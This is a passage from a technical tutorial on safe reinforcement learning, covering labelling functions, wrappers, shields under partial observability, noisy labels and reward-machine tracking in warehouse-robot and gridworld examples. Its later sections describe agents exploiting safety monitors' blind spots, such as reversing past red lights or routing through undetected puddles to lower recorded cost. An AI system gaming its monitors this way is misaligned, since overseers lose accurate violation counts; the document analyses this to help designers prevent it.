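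A designer who has only the camera can name the proposition `dark_patch`, which can be determined from the image, and give it a cost of 0.2. The budget then has its intended meaning as long as the 20% figure remains correct, and the log counts dark patches rather than spills. The washing monitor still can't determine from this proposition whether the wheels are wet.

### MASA's rule and the usual definition

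MASA requires labelling functions to read observations, not the environment's internal state. The documentation gives three reasons: this approach is compatible with partially observable environments, stays consistent when wrappers or abstractions change the environment, and combines easily with monitors based on automata or logic.

The compatibility argument holds for deployment, because a function that reads only observations can run unchanged on a real robot, where simulator variables aren't available. Its labels can still be wrong, as the dark patch example shows.

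Consistency under wrappers is a weaker argument for labelling observations, because a wrapper can change labels computed from the observation but not labels computed from the internal state. The argument about monitors supports having labels, but it is not a reason to prefer either kind, because a monitor works the same way with both.

MASA also uses the usual definition, L : S → 2^AP, in the introduction to its constraint code. In the colour gridworld from its tutorials, the two definitions agree because the observation is the number of the current cell, which is the whole state. They differ when the sensors miss part of the state. If a designer proves that a policy satisfies `G ¬spill` with L defined on states, but runs a labelling function on camera images, the proof does not cover the spills that the camera misses.

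A designer can follow MASA's rule and still use the true state in simulation. The simulator includes the hidden variables in the observation, the labelling function reads them, and an outer wrapper removes them before the observation reaches the agent. This goes against the rule's purpose, which is to discourage the use of hidden state, and the designer would need a different labelling function for the real robot.

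### Wrappers that break thresholds

Neural networks often learn better when all their inputs have a similar scale, so libraries include wrappers that rescale observations. The one in MASA's *Misc Wrappers* replaces each number x with

(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the running mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant. It then clips the result to lie between −10 and 10.

A labelling function written for metres and seconds gives wrong answers on these numbers without raising an error. Suppose the warehouse robot's function reads rescaled values by mistake:

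| Test in the code | Mean and standard deviation | What the test now means |
|---|---|---|
| speed above 1.0 | 0.8 and 0.4 m/s | faster than 1.2 m/s |
| distance to a person below 1.5 | 6 and 3 m | closer than 10.5 m |
| moisture reading is not zero | 0.02 and 0.14 | always true, since a dry reading becomes −0.14 |
| x between 20 and 24, for the washing station | any | never true, since the wrapper clips at 10 |

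The thresholds also drift. If the agent learns to drive faster and its mean speed rises to 1.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, `fast` comes to mean faster than 1.5 m/s. A robot moving at 1.4 m/s is labelled `fast` early in training but not later, so the log contains fewer breaches although the driving has not become safer.

MASA prevents this through the order of its wrappers. The standard construction function in *Basic Usage* applies the time limit, then the labelling wrapper, the constraint and the logging wrappers. The examples in *Vectorization and Normalization* then wrap the finished environment to add rescaling, so the agent receives rescaled numbers while the labelling function still reads the raw ones.

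Designers can also build the stack by hand, as MASA's *Wrapper Stack* shows. The code then checks that the constraint sits directly on a labelling wrapper. It doesn't check what that wrapper reads, so it would not detect a rescaling step underneath, perhaps in a sensor driver.

An example function in MASA's usage guide could fail in this way without raising an error. It converts the observation to an integer and returns `unsafe` if the result is 0. If the conversion fails, it returns the empty set, ∅. Some algorithms need each cell number as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in the position of the current cell and 0 everywhere else. Python can't convert such a list to an integer, so if the function received one at each step, it would always return ∅, and the log would record no unsafe steps even if the agent entered cell 0. Comparing how often each proposition is true before and after adding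 a wrapper would reveal the fault.

OmniSafe, another library for safe reinforcement learning, has separate wrappers for rescaling observations and costs. If someone rescales the cost but not the budget, a budget of 0.05 spills per trip no longer limits spills to that rate.

### Costs from the simulator's state

Many experiments label the underlying state, although MASA recommends labelling observations. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), who also work on MASA, define the labelling function L on the true state of an Atari game. The emulator holds this state in 128 bytes of memory, while the agent receives an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour channels. The costs used to train a predictor are computed from the true state, but the predictor's inputs are the images and actions so far.

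After training, the shield relies only on predicted costs, as in AMBS. The deployed system doesn't compute true labels, so its operators can't count real violations unless they add another way to detect them.

Safety Gym, the benchmark in which simulated robots avoid hazards, also computes costs from the simulator. It compares the robot's position with the centre of each hazard, while the agent receives simulated distance readings in 16 directions. Under the default settings, the strongest hazard reading gives the distance to the nearest hazard, so the agent can tell from the observation whether the robot is inside one. The matching condition therefore holds for hazards, and good results there are little evidence of how an agent would handle hidden dangers. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium, adds tasks with camera images, where a hazard behind the camera can produce a cost that the agent can't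 infer from the current image.

If the cause of a cost never appears in the agent's observations, the agent can learn only the average cost. Suppose a puddle with a cost of 1 lies around a blind corner on one trip in five. The agent can learn that the corner has an average cost of 0.2 per visit and go another way, but it can't learn to avoid the corner only when the puddle is there. If the cost stops falling during training, the reason may therefore be missing information rather than a weak algorithm.

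In simulation, designers can also test the matching condition directly by computing every label twice, once from the true state and once from the observation, and listing the steps where the two differ. Each difference comes from either a bug or a pair of situations that the sensors can't distinguish. A single difference shows that a guarantee about states does not carry over to the deployed labels, though finding none in a thousand simulated trips does not prove that none exists.

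### Wax that overheats and rice that spills

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests how missing information affects a real robot arm performing two cooking tasks. A learned world model predicts the results of the robot's actions, and a safety classifier uses the model's latent state to estimate how close the robot is to failure.

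In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. A colour camera shows only indirect signs of the temperature, such as melted patches, while an infrared camera measures it. The researchers recorded 180 trajectories in which a person lifted the pan by remote control. A program labelled a moment a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72 °C.

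One world model received only colour images and another received both colour and infrared images. For each, the researchers trained a *safety filter*, which lets the robot's normal policy act until the predicted risk is too high and then switches to a learned backup policy. The normal policy left the pan on the hotplate. With the filter that used infrared, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but with the colour-only filter it failed to lift the pan in 17 out of 20.

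Both filters learned from the same infrared labels, so the labels were not the problem. Training on accurate labels did not make up for an input that lacked the temperature.

#### Measuring what the camera reveals

Kim and colleagues measured this lack with *mutual information*, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y. They divided it by the total uncertainty about the label, H(Y), so 0 means the observation gives no information about the label and 1 means it fully determines the label.

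Normalised information can be more informative than accuracy, as the dark patch example shows. Suppose one floor patch in ten is dark, 20% of dark patches are wet and all other patches are dry. A function that calls every patch dry is right 98% of the time but misses every spill. The normalised information in the camera image is about 0.49, so roughly half the uncertainty about whether a patch is wet remains.

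| Input | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| extra sensor (infrared or touch) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 | 0.838 |
| both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.995 |

For the wax, the colour camera's accuracy is 87%, but its information score is only 0.221, compared with 0.801 for infrared. These scores are lower bounds because they depend on how well a simple classifier can extract the label from the network's encoding of the image, and a better classifier might extract more information. The wax figures also come from a small test set, since the researchers had 40 trajectories for this measurement and kept only a tenth for the final evaluation.

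#### Not seeing a violation and not foreseeing one

In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate and must not spill rice. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training trajectories. Here the label came from the colour image and marked a spill when more than five grains were visibly out of the bottle. The colour camera therefore detects a spill almost perfectly, with a score of 0.962, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can help with that.

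In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only colour images predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an *estimation gap*, because the observation doesn't show whether a violation is happening now. They call the rice problem a *prediction gap*, because the violation is clear when it happens but can't be predicted from earlier observations. Both can occur in the warehouse. For the camera-only robot, a wet dark patch creates an estimation gap. A worker stepping out from behind a shelf creates a prediction gap, because `human_near` becomes true at the right step but the robot is already driving at 1.4 m/s. Rewriting the labelling function can't fix the problem with the worker, since its output was already correct. The robot needs either earlier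 information, such as a ceiling camera's view behind the shelf, or a lower speed at every blind corner.

#### What the repairs cost

For the wax, the researchers trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well, so the infrared camera was needed only during training. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This training did not add temperature information to the colour images, and the information score was no better than before, at 0.15. It did improve the model's predictions about actions. The original colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of its test predictions, against 0.4% for the model with infrared input. In one recorded example, the original model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation. A filter trained on such predictions may detect that intervention is needed without having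 learned that lifting the pan helps.

The repaired filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with infrared input. On the brightness scale, where failure begins at 0.75, the filter with infrared input stepped in at 0.695 on average and the repaired filter at 0.522. If brightness rises linearly with temperature, these values are about 71 °C and 67 °C. Intervening early had little downside in this experiment, because lifting the pan was always the right response and the robot had no other work to finish. The researchers reported results for the best saved version of each filter, so a version chosen without such testing might do worse.

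For the rice, they kept the same model and made the shield stricter. They used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a threshold from past errors. They used 50 recorded spills to choose the predicted probability at which the shield steps in, aiming to let through about 12% of spill-causing actions. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the model without it.

After calibration, both shields allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the shield with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the shield without it in 18%. Calibration therefore made the two shields equally safe, but the one without touch blocked more harmless movements. The 12% target also assumes that new trials resemble the 50 recorded ones. In a warehouse, a new floor coating or shift pattern could break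 that assumption.

#### Learning to avoid the sight of failure

A simulation by the same researchers produced a worse outcome than excess caution. A small vehicle starts inside a hot circle and must leave before its heat exceeds a limit. In the colour images, signs of burning appear only after the vehicle has left the circle. The safety policy trained with infrared images accelerated out of the circle. The policy trained with colour images alone learned to stop inside it, where the vehicle overheated but the images never showed burning.

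The training labels came from the true heat in this case too. The classifier had to reproduce them from colour images, so it learned to recognise visibly burnt vehicles, and the policy avoided the sight of them. A warehouse robot could learn something similar if its labels depended on a camera it can point. It could look away from a dark patch, which would remove the label but not the puddle.

### Tracking every state the robot could be in

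A shield can account for the uncertainty by keeping a list of every state that fits the robot's observations and actions so far. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues call this list the *belief support*. After each step, the shield updates the list to include only states that the robot could have reached from the previous list and that fit the new observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, a single strategy would be safe for every state on the new list.

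Suppose a worker reports a spill in aisle A or aisle B but can't remember which. The list of possible states then has two entries, and each aisle is unsafe to enter in one of them, so the shield blocks both aisles. If the robot first drives to a point from which it can see into aisle A, one state is ruled out and the shield allows the robot into the dry aisle. A function of the current observation alone could not use this information once the robot turned away.

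Like other strict shields, this one ignores probabilities, so it is as cautious as a labelling function that labels every dark patch a spill. Its advantage is that it can use past observations to rule out a spill.

Each state on the list has an ordinary label, so a designer can derive two labels for the whole list. One contains every proposition true in at least one listed state, and the other contains those true in all of them. A cautious monitor should use the first for `spill` and the second for `wash`. If it counted a possible wash as a real one, a robot parked just short of the washing station could enter the clean room with dirty wheels.

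For a rule that forbids certain states, the shield's model must include everything that can really happen, just as Alshiekh and colleagues' abstraction must. If the robot must also reach a goal, the model must contain every possible transition and no impossible ones. Otherwise, the shield might rely on the robot going through a door that never opens.

Carr and colleagues also tried giving the agent the list without the shield. In their experiments on six gridworlds, this helped the agent learn but did not keep it safe. The list describes what could be true now, while safety depends on what an action could lead to. The full shield prevented unsafe choices during training and often sped up learning. The researchers also report that agents stayed safe after the shield was gradually removed, unlike Quint and colleagues' Space Invaders agent. However, there is no proof that an agent will stay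 safe without the shield.

*A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of states with logical deduction. The agent stores its observations in a *belief base* and combines them with rules supplied by an expert. In the test game, the agent crosses a grid with hidden monsters that it can smell from neighbouring cells. If it smells nothing, it can deduce that the neighbouring cells contain no monsters. The shield blocks every move that the agent doesn't know to be safe.

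This changes the rule itself. The agent can't check "the next cell is free", so Engesser and colleagues restrict their shield to conditions it can check, such as "I can deduce that the next cell is free". The shield protected the agent in their experiments and improved its results, though the game is small. The method can also leave the agent unable to move. If the agent smells a monster in the starting corner, at least one of the two neighbouring cells is deadly, and the shield blocks both unless the agent can deduce which. If the expert supplied a false rule, the agent could wrongly deduce that a deadly cell is free, and the shield would let it enter.

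### Rules about facts the agent lacks

The warehouse may have to impose a rule on a robot whose sensors it can't change. A *restraining bolt*, named after a device in Star Wars, is a separate component with its own sensors, its own propositions and a temporal-logic rule over them. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues describe a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can perceive its own position, the items and the places where people sit, but not who they are. Under the bolt's rule, the robot must serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors, so the bolt needs each guest's identity and age and a record of what they have received.

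The bolt sends the agent the current state of the automaton that tracks the rule's formula, and extra reward when the formula is satisfied. The agent never receives the ages. After about a minute of training in a simulation with two guests, it learned a policy that satisfied the rule.

Because the guests sat in fixed places, the agent could learn, without knowing why, that serving alcohol at one table earned no reward. If the guests changed seats before every party, the right drink could differ between two identical observations, and the agent would find out only after serving.

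The paper's main theorem doesn't address this difficulty. According to the theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton state. The proof assumes that, given these and the action, the hidden facts at the next step don't depend on the current hidden facts. This holds for fixed seats but not for a dark patch, because a patch that is wet now will still be wet when the robot reaches it. De Giacomo and colleagues do state that they don't guarantee compliance during or after training.

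The restraining bolt also has to keep running after training, because the policy takes the automaton state as an input. Simulated sensors can supply the bolt's propositions during training, but the real robot needs physical sensors to supply them.

In the warehouse, a bolt connected to the ceiling camera would help with the washing rule. If the camera detects that the robot has crossed a wet patch, the automaton moves to "contaminated", and the agent can go and wash even though its own sensors registered nothing. For the speed rule, the bolt gives the agent much less information. Its automaton has only the states "intact" and "violated", so it stays at "intact" while a worker approaches from behind a shelf and changes only once the robot is too fast and too close. Preventing that breach requires sending the camera's warning to the agent or to a shield, or making the robot slow down at every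 blind corner.

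## Wrong labels: noise, learned classifiers and exploited errors

The camera-only robot mislabels puddles because its images lack the necessary information. A labelling function can also be wrong when the information is available, because a sensor is noisy or a classifier has learned the wrong pattern. Unsafe steps are usually rare, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

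### A labeller that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the warehouse robot records 100,000 steps, of which 100 are in a spill. Its labeller detects 95% of the spill steps and falsely reports a spill on 1% of the others.

| | Labelled `spill` | Not labelled `spill` |
|---|---|---|
| In a spill | 95 | 5 |
| Not in a spill | 999 | 98,901 |

The labeller is right on 99% of steps, but only 95 of its 1,094 alarms (9%) are real. A program that never reported a spill would be right on 99.9% of steps. The alarms also become less reliable as the robot improves. If the robot halves its time in spills, the real alarms fall by half while the false ones stay at about 1,000, so fewer than 5% of alarms are real.

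*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a similar example from the office gridworld, where 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. A sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is present is only 65%.

To see what this does to a cost budget, let T be the number of steps in an episode, N the expected number of real spill steps, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The expected cost that the log records is

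s·N + f·(T − N) = f·T + (s − f)·N

For episodes of 100 steps, this is 1 + 0.94N. A robot that never enters a spill still has a recorded cost of 1, so no policy that uses all 100 steps can meet a budget of 0.5. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. Because false alarms accumulate with every step, the robot would mostly learn from the growing penalty to end its episodes quickly.

A designer who knows both error rates can correct the budget. To allow 0.1 real spill steps per episode, the budget on the recorded cost should be 1.094. However, this correction is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If the rate falls to 0.9%, the same budget allows about 0.21 real spill steps. If it rises to 1.1%, even a robot that never enters a spill exceeds the budget.

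A monitor that never leaves its "violated" state is even more sensitive. If errors at different steps are independent, 63% of harmless 100-step episodes contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and end as violations. If the monitor also adds a cost of 1 at every step after a violation, a harmless episode costs 37 on average instead of 1. The washing monitor recovers better, because a false `spill` label leads at most to an unnecessary wash, as long as the robot washes before it enters the clean room.

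Real errors often come in clusters. If false alarms come in runs of ten, for example when a robot crosses a shiny patch of floor, the same 1% rate affects only about 10% of harmless episodes. But clustering makes missed detections worse. If errors were independent, the labeller would almost certainly detect a robot at least once during ten steps in a puddle, but if it can't recognise that particular puddle, it misses all ten steps.

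The usual remedy of requiring two alarms in a row also works less well when errors cluster. If errors are independent, it reduces the share of harmless episodes with a recorded violation from 63% to about 1%. But it doesn't prevent the false alarms caused by the shiny patch, and it misses every spill that lasts one step.

### Three ways to track an automaton

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied how an agent can keep track of a reward machine when it can't see the true labels. Safety monitors have the same problem, since they are also automata that read labels. The agent has a model, such as a sensor or a neural network, that estimates the labels from its observations and actions so far. The paper compares three ways to use such a model:

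- *Naive* tracking feeds the model's best guess at each step to the automaton as if it were correct, so one mistake can affect every later state.
- *Independent belief updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates it with the probability of each label.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) trains a model to predict the automaton state directly from the whole history.

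If b(q) is the current probability of automaton state q and m(σ) is the estimated probability of label σ, IBU computes the new probability of state q′ as

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · m(σ)

where the sum is over all pairs of q and σ for which δ(q, σ) = q′.

IBU treats every label as an independent random event. In Li and colleagues' example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, and one cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, according to the robot's belief. If the robot digs there once, IBU gives a 0.3 probability that it has gold. This rises to 0.51 after a second dig and 0.83 after a fifth (1 − 0.7⁵). The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. IBU would be correct if the robot had dug in five independent cells, each with a 0.3 probability of containing gold.

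In the warehouse, this error could let a contaminated robot into the clean room. Suppose the robot waits just outside the washing station, and its position sensor gives a 10% probability that it is inside. After 20 steps, IBU gives an 88% probability that the wheels are clean, although the robot hasn't moved. The error can also make a monitor too cautious. If the robot stands for 10 steps on a dark patch that has a 20% chance of being wet, IBU puts the probability of contamination at 89%.

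Whether repeated readings should change the belief depends on how the sensor fails. In the coffee example, one detection gives a probability of 65%. If the sensor's errors are random and independent between readings, a second detection in the same cell should raise the probability to 99.5%. If the sensor repeats the same error every time, the probability should stay at 65%. IBU gives 88% in both cases.

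IBU also can't use new evidence about the past. Suppose the robot crosses the dark patch and a worker then reports that the patch was an old stain. The probability of contamination should fall to zero, but the washing monitor has no transition from "contaminated" to "clean" without a wash, so IBU leaves the probability at 20%. For a "violated" state with no way out, the probability can never fall. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that IBU can't always recover the correct probabilities when the agent sees only part of the state, however good the label model is. TDM can in principle recover them, but naive tracking can't because it never represents uncertainty.

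### What the agents did in 2024

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the gold mine and three other environments. In Traffic Light, the agent has to fetch a package without running a red light, using only a forward-facing camera. In Kitchen, it has to make sure three chores are done, but it can't see whether they are done until it enters the room. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches a word.

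Each label model for the last three environments was trained on 2,000 episodes generated by a random policy and marked with the true labels. The agents also received true rewards during training. The table shows what the agents learned to do in the first three environments.

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs in one nearby cell of worthless pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
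| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside | enters and does the chores |

The naive agent reverses through the junction so that its camera faces away from the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the best guess without seeing it is always "no violation". In Kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. IBU counts this chance again at every step, so after the agent has spent ten steps outside, IBU gives a 98% probability that any given chore has been done.

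Averaged over eight runs, TDM learned about as quickly as an agent with access to the true labels and performed about as well in all four environments. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. In Colour Matching, all three tracking methods learned an effective policy, partly because the agent could resolve doubtful cases by driving closer to a pillar.

TDM is accurate, but training it requires histories marked with the true automaton state, and the resulting model works for only one automaton. If the warehouse changes its washing rule, it must train a new model, whereas a labeller for `spill` and `wash` would still work. The training data may also contain few examples of violations, which are usually the rarest transitions in a safety monitor.

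### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the reward machine from noisy labels while the agent learns the task, whereas Li and colleagues' agents start with a correct machine. It samples ten possible label traces from each recorded episode, drawing every proposition according to its estimated probability. A logic-based learning program then looks for a small machine that explains most of the traces. It may leave rare traces unexplained, since they could result from sensor errors. The agent tracks the learned machine's state with IBU.

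The experiments set "sensor confidence" at 100%, 90% or 80%. The paper describes 80% confidence as a 20% error rate, but confidence appears to be the probability that a detection is real. If so, for a proposition that is true in 2 of 108 cells, a sensor with 80% confidence gives the right reading about 99.5% of the time. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find were noisy.

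One baseline was ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine as if all labels were correct. The other was a recurrent neural network without a machine. The tasks were set in the office gridworld and in WaterWorld, where the agent moves among floating coloured balls.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee, or coffee and mail | solved at every level | good only without noise | failed |
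| Visit A, B, C and D in order | solved at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | good only without noise | failed |
| Touch red, green and blue balls (two tasks) | solved at every level | good only without noise | learned more slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | solved at every level | failed even without noise | failed |

Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as an agent with a handwritten machine in most settings, though it often needed longer to learn. The paper presents returns only as curves, so the remaining differences are hard to measure. The researchers attribute ISA's failure on the last task to a time limit in their training setup, so it isn't evidence about noise.

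When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The small probability of a false "task completed" transition accumulated at every step, and the program ends an episode once the probability of being in a final state reaches 50%. At 1% per step, an episode would end after 69 steps. The machine that Prob-IRM learned accumulated this probability more slowly.

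With sensors at 80% confidence, performance was high on tasks with sequences of up to three locations, declined at four and fell sharply at five. If detections are independent, five in a row are all real only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so the learning program gets few correct examples.

Prob-IRM also requires noise-free information about when each episode ended and whether the agent succeeded or failed. In the warehouse, a person or a reliable sensor would have to supply this. The method can also omit a necessary step from the machine. If every route from the puddles to the clean room passed through the washing station, the method could learn a rule without the washing step, and this rule would fail in a building with a different layout.

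### Shields that use probabilities

A shield can also use probabilities without first turning them into yes-or-no labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) combines a neural network's estimates with logical rules to compute P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. In its driving example, the network gives an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% probability of a crash if the car accelerates toward an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

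The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the probability that the original policy π chooses a safe action.

The shield's correction can be very small. Suppose the camera-only robot plans to cross a dark patch with probability 0.9 and otherwise take a detour. Crossing is safe with probability 0.8, and the detour is always safe. The shield lowers the probability of crossing only to 0.88, so the risk of entering a spill falls from 18% to 17.6%. A strict shield that blocked dark patches would reduce this risk to zero.

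Yang, Marra and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective, which penalises policies with a low probability of safety. They report that both terms are necessary in practice. As with other fixed penalties, the designer has to choose the weight, and it sets no limit on how often violations occur.

They also prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, but only by the model's own estimate of safety. If the network gives a wet patch a 1% probability of being wet, the shield barely reacts. The estimates must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of the patches given a 20% probability are in fact wet. The basic facts in the logic program must also be independent, which they are not if one dirty lens affects the estimates for the left, right and front at once.

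The original shield usually checks only one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends it to *options*, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The method estimates an option's safety by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps and averaging over the ways the option could unfold. In a simulated city, across ten random seeds, the shielded agent committed 87% fewer violations during training than an unshielded agent with the same options. With a safety estimate trained beforehand, violations were close to zero.

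These tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't show how well the method works when labels are wrong. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent once the path is known. If crossing a dark patch takes ten steps, each safe with probability 0.8, and the patch is either wet or dry for the whole crossing, then the crossing is safe with probability 0.8, but multiplying gives 0.11. This is the gold-digging error again, although here it makes the shield too cautious.

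*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) gives each state a probability for every possible label. At each step, the program draws one label at random and passes only that label to the safety automaton, which treats it as correct. If the label leads to a violation state, the automaton stays there and the agent receives a penalty.

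Over many runs along the same path, the automaton ends up in each state as often as IBU predicts. This is correct if hazards appear and disappear at random, but repeated draws exaggerate the risk if the uncertainty is about one fixed puddle. With a 5% chance of drawing `spill` at each step, a robot that waits beside the puddle for 20 steps has a 64% chance of being in violation.

The paper's main idea is to introduce safety rules gradually. In a gridworld based on the game Minecraft, the agent first learns to avoid lava, and later learns that it may cross lava after collecting wood and visiting a workbench. It earned about as much reward as an unconstrained agent, with far fewer violations. In the shooting game ViZDoom, the paper's method had the fewest violations of those tested. These comparisons show the benefit of introducing the rules gradually but don't isolate the effect of uncertain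 labels.

Omi and colleagues also state a theorem that, if a safe policy exists, any violation penalty below the ordinary reward makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. The theorem holds if every ordinary step earns the same reward, but not in general. In the earlier choice between a quick, risky route and a slow, safe one, the risky route would still have the higher return at γ = 0.99 with a penalty of 0.001 per step after a spill.

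### Classifiers and vision-language models as labellers

The sensors in these examples have known or chosen error rates. A trained classifier's errors depend on its training data, and the rates may differ greatly between propositions. In one Prob-IRM experiment, the researchers replaced the artificial sensors with simple linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes in the office gridworld. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

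| Proposition | Average F1 | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| mail | 0.95 | 0.80–1.00 |
| coffee | 0.94 | 0.87–1.00 |
| locations A to D | 0.84–0.92 | 0.60–1.00 |
| office | 0.72 | 0.60–0.90 |
| fragile decorations (the hazard) | 0.59 | 0.40–0.80 |

The hazard, decorations, had the lowest score at 0.59, possibly because stepping on a decoration ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one example. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the classifier missed 41% of the decorations and 41% of its alarms were false. Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine both learned mediocre policies with these labels.

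Converting a classifier's probabilities into labels adds another source of error. With sensors at 80% confidence, a cutoff of 0.7 worked well in the coffee task, but 0.9 rejected every detection, so Prob-IRM couldn't learn a useful reward machine.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can label propositions without special training. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Traffic Light by giving it a picture of the grid and asking for the colour of the agent's cell. Naive tracking and IBU were nearly as accurate with GPT-4o's answers as with the outputs of a classifier trained on true labels.

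This was an easy test for a vision model because the scene was a simple drawing and the question had a one-word answer. The 100 test episodes came from a random policy, and no agent trained on GPT-4o's labels. Newer models are more capable, but a designer would still have to measure their errors on the warehouse's cameras and hazards.

That measurement takes more data than one might expect from an overall accuracy figure. To estimate the miss rate, the designer needs images of real spills. As with the 100 test drives without a slide, a labeller that detects 100 spills out of 100 could have a true miss rate of about 3.6%. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 uses up an entire budget of 0.01 spill steps per 100-step episode. Confirming that the rate is well below that takes tens of thousands of images without spills.

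The test images also have to resemble what the robot will see after training. A random policy may seldom reach the far end of the warehouse, even though a trained one may pass through it on every trip. For Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues removed this mismatch by continuing to train their label models on data from the improving policy. They wanted to check that partial observability is hard to handle even without the mismatch and with almost unlimited data.

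### When training finds the labeller's mistakes

So far, the robot's behaviour has affected how often the labeller is wrong only by accident. Training can make the connection systematic. The expected cost in the log is

recorded cost = real cost + false alarms − missed violations

An agent trained to reduce the recorded cost can do so by entering fewer spills or by entering spills that the labeller misses. The training signal is the same in both cases.

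Suppose the labeller detects every spill except those under a skylight, where glare hides the water. If skylight puddles make up 5% of the spills in the test set, its detection rate is 95%. The robot has three routes:

| Route | Reward | Real spill steps | Recorded spill steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry detour | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| through a puddle in ordinary light | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| through a puddle under the skylight | 10 | 1 | 0 |

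The rewards are the same as in the earlier Lagrange multiplier example, where the best policy within a budget of 0.2 earned 8.8 on average. With this labeller and the same budget, the best policy drives through the skylight puddle on every trip, earns 10 and has a recorded cost of 0. The labeller then detects none of the puddles the robot drives through, rather than 95% of them.

If the agent tries the skylight route during exploration, training reinforces that choice because it brings a high reward and no recorded cost. This can happen without the agent knowing that a labeller exists, but the errors must follow a pattern that the agent's actions can exploit. If the labeller missed a random 5% of spill steps everywhere, no puddle would look safer than another. The incentive is also weaker if real spills reduce the reward, for instance because wet wheels slow the robot down.

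Experimental evidence that agents exploit wrong labels is limited. Li and colleagues' agents, which reversed through red lights or waited outside the kitchen, show how a bad tracker can mislead a policy, but they trained on true rewards and gained nothing from the wrong labels. Kim and colleagues' simulated vehicle is a closer example, because its policy trained on a learned classifier's output and stopped where the camera never showed any burning.

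In Prob-IRM, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in its estimated probability of success minus the increase in its estimated probability of failure. If a robot has collected coffee and waits where each reading gives a 1% probability of being at the office, it would receive a total reward of about 0.5 over 69 steps without delivering anything. A real delivery earns more, so waiting is the better strategy only if delivery is difficult or slow. The paper reports that episodes ended too early for this kind of reason, but it doesn't test whether agents learned to cause it.

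None of these experiments trains a policy on a labeller's output and then compares the labeller's miss rate before and after training. That comparison would show how much of the drop in recorded cost is real.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to keep the learned labeller out of training. A simulator can supply true labels for the costs, as it supplied true rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments, and the robot uses the learned labeller only after deployment. Training then gives the policy no incentive to exploit the labeller's mistakes. But the simulator has to contain the relevant hazards, and any further training in the real warehouse brings that incentive back.

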